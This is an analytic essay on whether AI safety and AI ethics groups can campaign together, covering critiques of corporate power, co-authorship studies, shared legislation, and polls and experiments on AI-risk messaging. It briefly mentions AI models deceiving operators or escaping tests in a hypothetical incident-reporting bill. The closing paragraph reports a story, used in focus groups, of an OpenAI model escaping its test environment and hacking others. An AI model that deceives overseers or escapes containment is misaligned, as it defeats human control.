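Some people who want AI safety and AI ethics to work together blame unaccountable power, whether or not anyone profits from it. A few companies can decide, with little oversight, to build systems that put everybody else at risk. Even crude systems can do great harm if the companies sell them for jobs they can't do, from medical decisions to nuclear command, and the companies may lose control of systems that are close to superintelligence. Because the same few companies make the decisions behind both dangers, researchers could go on disagreeing about the science while they campaigned together to slow research, counter hype and force the companies to answer to the public.

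But the size of the harm affects the remedy. Wind farms kill birds, and most people conclude that the builders should choose better sites rather than stop building. Someone who thinks AI is crude but useful might likewise want to fix its faults and keep it. A halt to research makes most sense to someone who expects a catastrophe. A shared opponent is enough for these two to campaign together, but it doesn't settle what the law should require. They might jointly demand that companies test their models, then disagree over whether to test for racial bias or for the ability to escape human control.

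In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, argues that AI could slowly and irreversibly corrode liberal democracy by adding to the concentration of capital, even if it works exactly as its makers intend and nobody means harm. On this view, corporate power is itself the catastrophe, not just the cause of one. A researcher worried about loss of control could accept the whole argument and still have a separate problem to solve, because a perfectly controllable system would be enough to bring about the future Butterick fears.

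### Matching the industry's money

By spring 2026, Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, claimed to have raised $140 million to support the AI industry. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. That March, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew a couple of hundred people at most, according to Transformer.

Alex McCoy works on left-wing alliances for Humans First, the data-center campaign with Tea Party roots. McCoy told Transformer that AI safety will never outweigh the industry's money and influence unless it is "allied to constituencies" with power of their own. McCoy expects Congress to legislate on AI eventually and thinks the groups that are organized by then will shape the result. Money buys lobbyists and access, which are most valuable while an issue is technical and few voters follow it. Once the issue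 can decide elections, a donation may lose a politician more votes than it gains. Unions and parents' groups can threaten politicians with the loss of far more votes than a few hundred safety researchers can.

McCoy expects the big protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, and calls these the "symptoms" of unaccountable billionaires concentrating power in their companies. Left-wing organizers often say that a movement should put the people most affected at its center. McCoy agrees, on the practical grounds that those people will fight the hardest.

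John Sherman, whom the Center for AI Safety dropped in 2025, now runs the AI Risk Network. He still cares most about extinction but wants to approach the subject by "side roads". Transformer illustrates the idea with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a developer is building a data center behind the local school, and the daughter is thinking of leaving college for construction work. Sherman would recruit all of them, using ordinary people from their own communities as messengers, to make unsafe AI bad for business.

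Very little of Sherman's plan requires a critique of capitalism. The father can object to his employer's policy and the neighbors to the data center without any theory connecting the two. The strategic argument therefore supports a broad base more directly than structural language. McCoy's "disease" adds a common opponent. Without one, the father and the neighbors have no particular reason to help each other, or to help anyone worried about extinction.

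Advocates of a broad base also say that restraint hasn't earned any goodwill. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, applied only to the largest and costliest models and asked developers mainly for safety plans, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Its sponsors didn't attack capitalism, but the leading AI companies still fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Advocates argue that if a moderate bill provokes that much opposition, moderates have little to lose by naming their opponent. However, the bill did pass both houses of the legislature, and nobody knows whether it would have passed if its sponsors had presented it as an attack on corporate power.

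Leicht replies that a movement for every grievance would drop extinction from its demands. Supporters of a broad movement answer that concern about extinction has little support to lose, since a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation found it last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. That is a good reason to look for allies, but the allies may not push for AI safety, and any strong enough to beat the industry could also ignore it. In April 2026, soon after Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a bill for a moratorium on data centers, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* judged that the populist surge wasn't going quite as safety advocates had hoped.

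Union leaders object to both unsafe AI and corporate power. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, calling a race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous". A safety group could say the same. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers complained that "a handful of billionaires want all the profits". His complaint would still apply to a perfectly safe system that made those billionaires richer.

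### Allies who doubt that AI is powerful

Structural critique appeals most naturally to the left, but many on the left don't believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. In a February 2026 Transformer article, *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans found much the same claim, that language models predict or rearrange words and understand nothing, in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". The claim comes mostly from the linguist Emily Bender, whose 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru and others described language models as "stochastic parrots".

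Kagan-Kans compares dismissing AI as next-word prediction to the old argument that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the air. In both cases, people treat a rough description of how something works as a measurement of what it can do. The comparison is fair. We have to test a system to find out what it can do, even if predicting the next word sounds trivial.

The doubters have reasons to be suspicious. Technology investors had spent much of the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, said that newcomers can't understand why executives who warn about the end of the world are building the technology anyway. Some readers also rejected the portrait of the doubters. A historian replied that scholars in the humanities mostly worry about what chatbots do to students, not about whether chatbots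 work.

This doubt is a practical problem for the coalition. If AI is a confidence trick, the right response is to expose it and wait for the bubble to burst, and a treaty on superintelligence is unnecessary. A campaign that recruited people angry at the companies might find that many of them regarded its central fear as the companies' own advertising. Politicians are less dismissive than intellectuals. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, told Kagan-Kans that constituents brought up their worries about AI's abilities unprompted.

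The technology journalist Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, pointing to polls in which more Americans were worried than enthusiastic, local campaigns that had stopped data centers, and public support for the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. He gives left-wing critics much of the credit, and some to the AI executives who keep announcing that they will automate everyone's job. These defeats for the industry did not depend on anyone believing that AI could escape human control, so they show that criticism of the companies can mobilize people, but not that it helps with catastrophic risk.

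Catherine Bracy takes a third view, that the left can't win without structural analysis but that phrases like "surveillance capitalism" leave most people cold. Bracy's organization, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labor, civil rights and consumer groups in California, so Bracy has every reason to want structural arguments to work. Yet *The Critics are Right* mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans. Bracy thinks Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley do better because conservatives talk about children, relationships and the dignity of work, and attributes much of the left's progress with the public to the industry's awful behavior. This is an organizer's judgment, not a measurement, but it can't be explained by hostility to structural arguments. It is also compatible with Fain's way of talking, which blames the people who take the profits and never mentions a system.

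### What closeness to the companies has cost

Critics have long treated AI safety as a branch of the industry, and some insiders can see why. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, made much the same comparison with oil companies as Scott Alexander but drew a harsher lesson. In a survey of AI safety experts quoted by Transformer, he said that "you might think that something was going wrong". A former Biden official said that people on the left in Washington regard effective altruists, who supplied much of the field's early money and talent, as "the devil".

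Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, explained the hostility toward the AI safety movement while working at OpenAI. People in the movement raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students and try to keep some research secret. Ngo doesn't think this makes them selfish, but outsiders can't inspect their motives and push back because an ambitious faction would do the same things. Ngo advises work that informs the public and keeps power from concentrating. That advice would apply to the movement's own power as much as to Google's, and following it doesn't require attacking anyone. A later reviewer thought the post had little practical value, because any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will polarize unless the electoral system changes.

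Some of the grievances in AI ethics are personal. Google forced Gebru out in 2020 after a dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her, but Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, didn't. When CNN asked why, he said her concerns weren't as "existentially serious" as machines taking over. The computer scientist Deborah Raji told Lovely that much of the animosity came from one side having "way more money and power than the other".

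Another critic, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, has called talk of existential risk a tactic to prevent meaningful action in the present. Lovely checked this claim against the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement. Most of the nearly 700 were academics, only one ran a publicly traded company, and none worked for Amazon, Apple or IBM. Raji had a milder suspicion, which Lovely found more believable, that if technology companies must be the villain, they would prefer the danger to be abstract and distant.

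The best-known protest of this kind came two days before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. The AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and AI Now also signed. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that the signatories complained of a "closed door event" that concentrated on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms, and that dealing with such harms would "lay the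 foundations for managing future risks".

The letter is mixed evidence for the trust argument. Its signatories did connect existential risk with corporate influence, an association safety advocates would like to shed. But they were writing to a government about its agenda and guest list, and safety groups could have denounced Google without getting the TUC invited. The signatories also didn't deny that future systems might be dangerous. A few critics did attend, including Amba Kak of AI Now, who told ministers and executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*).

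The organizers have since kept demanding a say. Adam Cantwell-Corn, who spoke for Connected by Data in 2023, now leads the TUC's policy on AI and wrote its AI plan, *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*. The TUC's Kate Bell, who complained in 2023 of "tech bros and politicians" shaping AI's future, now says that AI "could have transformative potential" and that public money for it must not end up with "billionaire tech bosses" (TUC). In *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, its evidence to Parliament, the TUC asks for union involvement in governing AI and stronger bargaining rights over new technology. Connected by Data reports more than 140 participants in the civil-society network it started (*Annual Report 2025–26*).

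Later summits cast some doubt on the complaint that existential risk had crowded out everything else. At the 2025 Paris summit, speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onward, yet RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* found that discussion of current harms was also "notably muted". Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* concedes that Bletchley was exclusive but concludes that no other summit came as close to concrete requirements on technology companies. Existential risk and current harms lost attention together, as one would expect if the wish to build AI quickly was crowding out both.

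The distrust has limits, at least among unions. In spring 2026 the AFL-CIO's technology institute helped lead a letter asking Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, signed the letter after it had been sent. Bracy, however, still complains that AI safety groups "seem to save their harshest critiques for us".

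### Whether a critique is true and whether voicing it helps

Many of the arguments on both sides confuse whether competition for profit makes AI more dangerous with whether saying so helps the coalition. The first question depends on how companies behave and the second on how listeners react, so evidence about one doesn't answer the other. A critique can drive away a senator whose vote the coalition needs even if it is true, or draw a large audience even if it is false.

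Lovely's article ends by moving from evidence of corner-cutting to a picture of trillion-dollar companies on one side and civil society on the other. Google's conduct over Bard doesn't show that people in civil society would cooperate, or that the "capitalism versus humanity" framing would gain them anything. One reader who replied to Lovely's post about the article, *My cover story in Jacobin on AI*, separated the strength of the argument from its likely reception. The reader thought the article was the strongest case yet for leftists to take the problem seriously, but worried that its many references to effective altruism would put them off.

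McCoy's talk of symptoms and disease reasons in the opposite direction. A crowded protest against a data center is good evidence that data centers anger people, but not that billionaires' power would cause an AI system to escape control. A warning can benefit a company and still be correct, yet some critics on the left also infer that extinction risk must be hype because the hype would benefit the companies. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told Lovely she wished people associated the fear of extinction less with industry, because it was on its merits "a very anti-industry belief". She said that if companies are building something that could kill everyone, the law should restrict them severely.

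People who favor silence make a similar mistake when they point to the Soviet Union or China. Those examples are evidence against the claim that capitalism is the main cause, but they don't show that criticizing companies loses votes. A law that binds American companies may need those votes even if governments would race as well. Leicht's warnings, by contrast, are about what happens to a movement that recruits on anger at companies, so they aren't evidence that the accusations against the companies are false.

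Bracy separates the two questions better than most, but goes too far in writing that it "doesn't really matter" politically whether AI is about to match human intelligence. It matters once the coalition has to choose a remedy. A law that makes unsafe releases expensive should remove much of the danger if the pursuit of profit is the main cause. But if the main cause is rivalry between governments, the same law would slow American companies while the race continued elsewhere, and the coalition would have put its effort into the wrong bill.

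## Studies of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

If researchers in AI safety and AI ethics hardly work together, structural critiques of technology companies would do little to divide them further, and might attract people who have stayed away from the coalition. Two large studies of publications give some idea of how separate the two groups are.

### Who writes papers with whom

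*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* starts with 102,329 papers presented between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety. Its two authors listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". They kept papers that matched at least one term, then used a language model to remove those mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

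A paper's score is the share of its matched terms that come from the safety list. A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and any other is mixed. For example, a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. Of the papers, 44.6% were pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed. Each author also got a score based on all of their papers together.

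The study then linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network of 4,564 researchers, 83.1% of the links joined members of the same camp. Of the links involving safety researchers, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. (Both are below 83.1% because links between the camps are included in both camps' percentages but counted only once in the total.) The separation was significantly greater than in networks with randomly shuffled labels or links.

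However, 51% of those 4,564 repeat authors had mixed scores, meaning they had used terms from both lists. The three percentages fit together exactly if the network contains only two groups, so the calculation seems to have either left out the people with mixed scores or assigned each of them to a camp. The 83.1% figure therefore makes the division look clearer than it is.

The study also claims that the two fields depend on a small number of people to connect them. It traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected authors.

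| Measure | Actual network | Camp labels shuffled | Links rewired at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Chains through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The abstract attributes this concentration to 5% of papers, but the results rank authors. More importantly, the top 5% of authors would carry almost as many of the chains if the camp labels meant nothing. Most of the dependence on them arises because some researchers have far more co-authors than others, whatever their field. Removing the 400 best-connected people raised the share of links within a camp from 83.1% to 90.7%, which is better evidence that prolific authors connect the camps.

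Some of the apparent distance between the camps also reflects how scattered ethics research is. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But the figure was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, while for pairs of safety researchers it was 23.6%.

The keyword method also defines the safety camp oddly. Its list includes "jailbreaking", "interpretability" and "testing", so an engineer who stops chatbots from swearing may count as a safety researcher without having any opinion about extinction. The study also leaves out preprints and journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Much of their work never reaches these conferences.

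### Shared problems and mutual silence

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh covered more of that work by sorting papers according to source. Their ethics collection is the 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Their 1,780 safety papers, which include preprints, come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

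Most of the papers (95.4%) showed "disengagement", meaning they scored low on both. Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much debate, 59 engaged with the other field and built on it, and 32 confronted it. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of those 32.

Low scores don't show disengagement as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it, which is a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields. Someone who has found a better way to detect bias in hiring software has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. The scores were also hard to assign. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

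Researchers in the two fields rarely talk to each other, but they study many of the same problems, including opaque systems, weak governance, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, undisclosed training data, malicious use, and systems that fail when conditions change. They usually have different goals. With opaque systems, for example, an ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps a rejected loan applicant challenge the decision, while a safety researcher wants to know what the model is computing so that engineers can control it.

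About two dozen of the 163 papers discuss races between AI developers or states. The mildest structural critique, that competition undermines safety precautions, is common ground among these few researchers who engage with the other field. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation enforceable. The sample is small, though, and a language model sorted the papers by theme without an independent human check.

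### What publication records leave out

Neither study can show whether two groups would support the same bill. People often write papers together because they share a laboratory, a supervisor or a grant, and they can still testify on opposite sides. Researchers who have never met can sign the same letter. Citations would be no better a guide to alliances, since a researcher may cite a paper to attack it.

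The records also omit most of the people the fracture argument is about, because unions, conservative campaigners and national-security officials rarely publish at computer science conferences. Counting joint papers does not show that safety, ethics and labor groups have backed some of the same bills. Neither study tested whether researchers became more divided after hearing criticism of corporate power.

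Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also didn't study private funding, lobbying or geopolitical interests, which they concede "may be the primary drivers of radical confrontation". Their findings therefore can't settle whether researchers clash because they disagree or because different people pay them.

### Values, facts, discipline or money

An earlier paper, *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), argues that the idea of two camps causes some of the trouble. It begins with the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and researchers concerned with present harms criticized it for dwelling on speculative ones. Once people sort themselves into two groups, they stereotype each other more easily. There are also fewer "surprising validators",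 people who can credibly vouch for the other side's argument because nobody expects them to agree with it. The many authors with mixed scores in *Mind the Gap!* could play that role.

Bristow and colleagues trace the divide partly to a factual disagreement. Safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. That disagreement leads to others about urgency, funding and whether the other side is sincere. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found a similar split between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Many respondents didn't know specific safety concepts, so some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. Even so, 78% agreed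 that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

There is less evidence for a split over values. Bristow and colleagues associate safety with protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics with putting the worst-off first, but this is their interpretation of the two research agendas, and they didn't measure anyone's values. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked 93 researchers to rate four risks, including skill erosion, biased decisions and human extinction. Technical, social and governance researchers largely agreed on how serious each risk was, and on average they rated both biased decisions and extinction as high risks. But recruiting was mostly through a conference that brings safety and ethics together, so the sample probably has too few people who want nothing to do with the other camp.

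A larger panel also rated both technical and structural dangers among the most severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in several anonymous rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and concentration of power was also in the top five. This suggests that experts can take both kinds of danger seriously, though the averages could hide two camps that each gave top marks to their own concern. The method is also partly designed to reduce disagreement.

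Researchers' discipline has a clearer effect. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers worked with other disciplines significantly less often than social or governance researchers did, and saw less advantage in studying human subjects than social researchers did. The two fields don't fully agree on what counts as good evidence, which makes their factual disagreements harder to settle.

None of these studies measured the effect of money on the divide, though researchers notice it. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that the joint conference still leaned toward safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". *Closing the Gap*, by the newsletter writer bradleclerc, describes largely separate funders, including ten foundations that in October 2025 pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI and democracy, education, culture, labor and security. Separate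 funding could keep the fields apart without making them hostile, and it could also be a result of the split.

If the main disagreement is about facts, criticism of technology companies need not divide safety researchers from ethics researchers. Bristow and colleagues report that both groups worry about competitive pressure and think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously. The two groups do split over the charge that talk of extinction serves the companies. A safety researcher can accept that Google is too powerful and still resent being accused of promoting it.

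### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing why

People can agree on a law even if they never agree on the theory behind it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". In the version most relevant here, people agree on a particular outcome and a modest reason for it, and leave out their deeper principles. For example, some people want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine, but both groups can support the same statute.

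Sunstein also describes how the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission wrote sentencing guidelines. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but the available evidence wasn't detailed enough to set them. The commission gave up on both approaches and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

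This approach makes losing less damaging, because the losing side can still argue for its principles later. It doesn't guarantee a good rule, as Sunstein points out, since people can agree on something unjust. It also doesn't support a general ban on criticizing capitalism. Sunstein's case for avoiding grand theories is mainly about judges, who have to decide many cases together and lack a democratic mandate. Sunstein sees no such taboo in democratic politics, and credits large theories with a role in the New Deal and the women's and environmental movements.

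*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to researchers divided between near-term and long-term concerns about AI. Stix and Maas recommend it when a disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. Their suggested areas include military AI, disinformation, surveillance and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. On surveillance, one researcher might want to protect people's privacy now, while another fears that a future government could use AI to make its values permanent. Both could support the same limits on the technology.

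Stix and Maas assume that researchers have more influence when they present a united front. They contrast the nanotechnology community, which quarreled publicly in 2003, with scientists who opposed missile defenses during the Cold War and helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting them. A few selected cases can't show that unity was decisive. But the missile example fits the proposal well, because those scientists remained largely in agreement on concrete policy goals.

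An agreement between parties who know they disagree doesn't have the weakness of the alliances Critch describes, which form around a vague word. But a speech about corporate greed may still embarrass the parties in front of donors or voters.

### An incident-reporting rule with two sponsors

A safety group and a warehouse workers' union might both support a bill requiring companies to report serious AI incidents to a regulator within 15 days. The safety group would want early warning that models are deceiving their operators or escaping from tests. The union would want a record of injuries and unfair dismissals caused by automated management, which it could use in bargaining. They would share the modest reason that nobody can fix failures that companies keep secret.

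The union can tell its members that the companies put profit before workers, and the safety group can tell senators that the bill protects the country, without either endorsing what the other says. A conflict arises if the union asks for a preamble blaming the incidents on concentrated corporate power, because the safety group would then have to endorse that explanation as well as the rule.

Even without a preamble, the sponsors have to define an incident. California's high threshold for catastrophic risk would exclude nearly everything that happens in a warehouse, while a definition limited to harm to people would exclude a model that escapes from a test and hurts nobody. The sponsors could list both kinds of event, but they would still have to decide whether employers must report as well as developers, and whether the public may read the reports. The union needs access to the reports, but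 the safety group may want to keep details of a dangerous weakness secret.

Stix and Maas recognize that people who skip the underlying argument may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break down suddenly when a new question comes up. They may also miss a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Vague wording only postpones the disagreement. If a bill says "serious incidents" and leaves the definition to the regulator, officials who took no part in the bargain will decide which sponsor gets what it wanted. Stix and Maas therefore advise tying such agreements to specific policies, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

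However, specific wording can't settle priorities. Suppose the regulator can investigate only 40 reports a year and receives 30 about escaped or deceptive models and 300 about workplaces. Each sponsor will want its own cases investigated first. Or suppose a committee chair offers to pass the bill if it exempts employers. The safety group would keep almost everything it wanted, while the union would lose almost everything. If the safety group accepted, the alliance would split over the scope of one clause, even if no one had criticized capitalism.

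## Experiments and polls on how voters react to different accounts of AI risk

A simple experiment could test whether structural critique drives conservatives away. Researchers would write a warning about AI, include a paragraph blaming corporate power in half of the copies, and compare how many conservatives who read each version accept the warning and support a remedy. Several studies come close, mostly because their messages happen to mention tycoons, elites or profits. Few of them separate the effect of the blame from that of the rest of the message, and even fewer publish its effect on conservatives.

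### Tycoons, elites and "the powerful"

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested three short political speeches in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy during the four weeks before the 2024 US election. An optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs. A pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, with benefits "increasingly concentrated in the hands of tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. A balanced speech combined the two and kept a line about tycoons. All three were attributed to an invented politician with no party, and a control group read nothing.

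The table gives the effect of each speech compared with the control group, in percentage points. The row on big technology companies combines support for stronger regulation and for breaking up monopolies, and covers the 10,877 people who passed an attention check.

| Outcome | Optimistic (no tycoons) | Balanced (tycoons) | Pessimistic (tycoons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
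| Wants constraints on big technology companies | +2.4 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Willing to sign a petition about AI | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, so the pessimistic speech enlarged an existing majority. That increase is hard to attribute to the speech's mention of tycoons, because support for constraining big technology companies rose just as much after the optimistic speech, which never mentions tycoons. Fear for jobs probably explains most of the increase, since readers of the pessimistic speech were 12.1 points more likely than the control group to mention job losses when they explained their views.

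The effects didn't differ significantly between people on the left, in the center and on the right. That counts against the idea that a passing complaint about tycoons moves conservatives in the opposite direction. But a small difference could have gone undetected, and two of the three countries have conservative parties quite unlike the Republican Party.

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, fits the results for only two of the speeches. The optimistic and balanced speeches each made readers less willing to sign a petition, by about five points in the United States. The pessimistic speech, which was the most hostile to the industry, did not reduce willingness, and it raised it by 6.7 points among people over 65. About 43% of participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 people again a couple of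 months later, they found no effect of the speeches on policy views.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has publicly warned against preemption. The survey asked whether people agreed with five quotations, without saying who wrote them. In one, the conservative Josh Hawley accuses AI of working against "the working man" and operating to "install a rich and powerful elite", and 44% of voters agreed. Only Pope Leo XIV's call on AI's builders to "cultivate moral discernment" drew more agreement, at 60%. The three quotations favorable to AI drew less: 38% agreed with Sam Altman about scientific progress, 35% with David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, about cutting red tape, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen, who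 calls developing AI a moral obligation.

Toscano and Stone report that the quotations from the pope and Hawley had the highest net agreement of the five. Altman's had net agreement of 20 points (38% agreed and 18% disagreed), so if 44% agreed with Hawley, fewer than about 24% can have disagreed with him. The published results for the quotations aren't split by party, however. If half the voters were Republicans and half Democrats, Hawley's 44% could mean that 44% of each party agreed, or 68% of one and 20% of the other.

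Hawley also combines the accusation with appeals to liberty, the worth of labor and love of country. Some respondents may have agreed with those appeals and ignored the accusation against the elite. That would fit Catherine Bracy's impression that Hawley succeeds by talking about the dignity of work. Either way, the wording is very different from "capitalism causes AI risk".

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* comes closest to the clean experiment. The institute, a nonprofit that studies how to talk about social problems, published it in May 2026, but the survey experiments date from July 2022 to March 2023. Of the 8,255 participants, 7,867 took part in three rounds of surveys and the rest in interviews, group discussions and a pilot. In the surveys, some participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds and a control group read none. Everyone then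 rated statements about bias in AI and policies to limit it. About 40% were Republicans or leaned Republican.

Several messages blamed the industry outright. One said that society puts corporate profits above the public interest. Another said that the American system is "rigged to benefit a few people", who use AI to keep their wealth and power, and a variant named big corporations instead of the rich. The FrameWorks Institute published effects only for messages that support its recommendations, and these aren't among them. They may have had little effect, but the published figures don't show whether they backfired.

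Results are available for a milder pair of messages, both of which compare AI to an echo. One says AI echoes society's biases, and the other says it echoes the interests of "people in positions of power", because society gives them much control and everyone else very little. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than in the control group for the version about power, and 1.75% higher for the other version. A few sentences about power seem to have made the warning more persuasive, though the institute compared each version only with the control group and not with the other version.

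That warning was about discrimination, not catastrophe, and the results aren't broken down by party. A breakdown would have been unreliable anyway. The last round split 3,379 people among 14 messages and a control group, so about 225 people read each message, and only about 90 of them would have been Republicans. That is enough to detect a large loss of support among Republicans, but not a modest one.

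### Jobs, children, inequality and extinction

Even if the coalition can safely mention inequality, it might do better to talk about something else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared six themes in October 2025 by testing 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. The Seismic Foundation, which wants more public engagement with AI risk, led the work.

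The method was maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent had to pick the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often would score around zero.

Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by messages about children, while those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average. The inequality messages did best among 25-to-34-year-olds. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which is consistent with the national-security themes that worked on conservative lawmakers.

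The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which is too strong. It was worst or second-worst for most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

Scores like these only measure how messages compare with each other. Suppose 80% of people would sign a petition after a message about jobs and 70% after one about inequality. The inequality message would lose most comparisons with the jobs message and get a low score, even though it persuaded a large majority. The low score is a reason to lead with jobs, but it doesn't measure whether the inequality message repels anyone. There was also no control group, so the results couldn't show whether a message had put people off.

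The themes also overlap outside the test. An Illinois participant in one of the foundation's focus groups complained that rich people and "tech bros" see only "dollar signs". In the foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Many voters would blame technology companies even if a campaigner talked only about jobs.

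Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a public movement narrowly focused on AI safety could backfire. But they think anger about jobs and chatbots could lead to audits, liability and transparency rules that would also help with catastrophic risks, if campaigners deliberately connected the issues. Their experiment didn't test that claim, and they admit that the pressure might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

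The best recent evidence on conservatives comes from focus groups in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds the research firm held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and finally to specific laws, such as those on government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch".

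The script argued for regulation on the grounds that the companies had failed to take safety seriously, and it warned about people using AI to gain control over others. According to Engagious, the final version worked with men and women of both ideologies. So conservatives accepted a complaint about corporate conduct as part of the case for safety rules. The firm doesn't report testing a script without that complaint, or one that blamed billionaires or inequality.

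In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard the story, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

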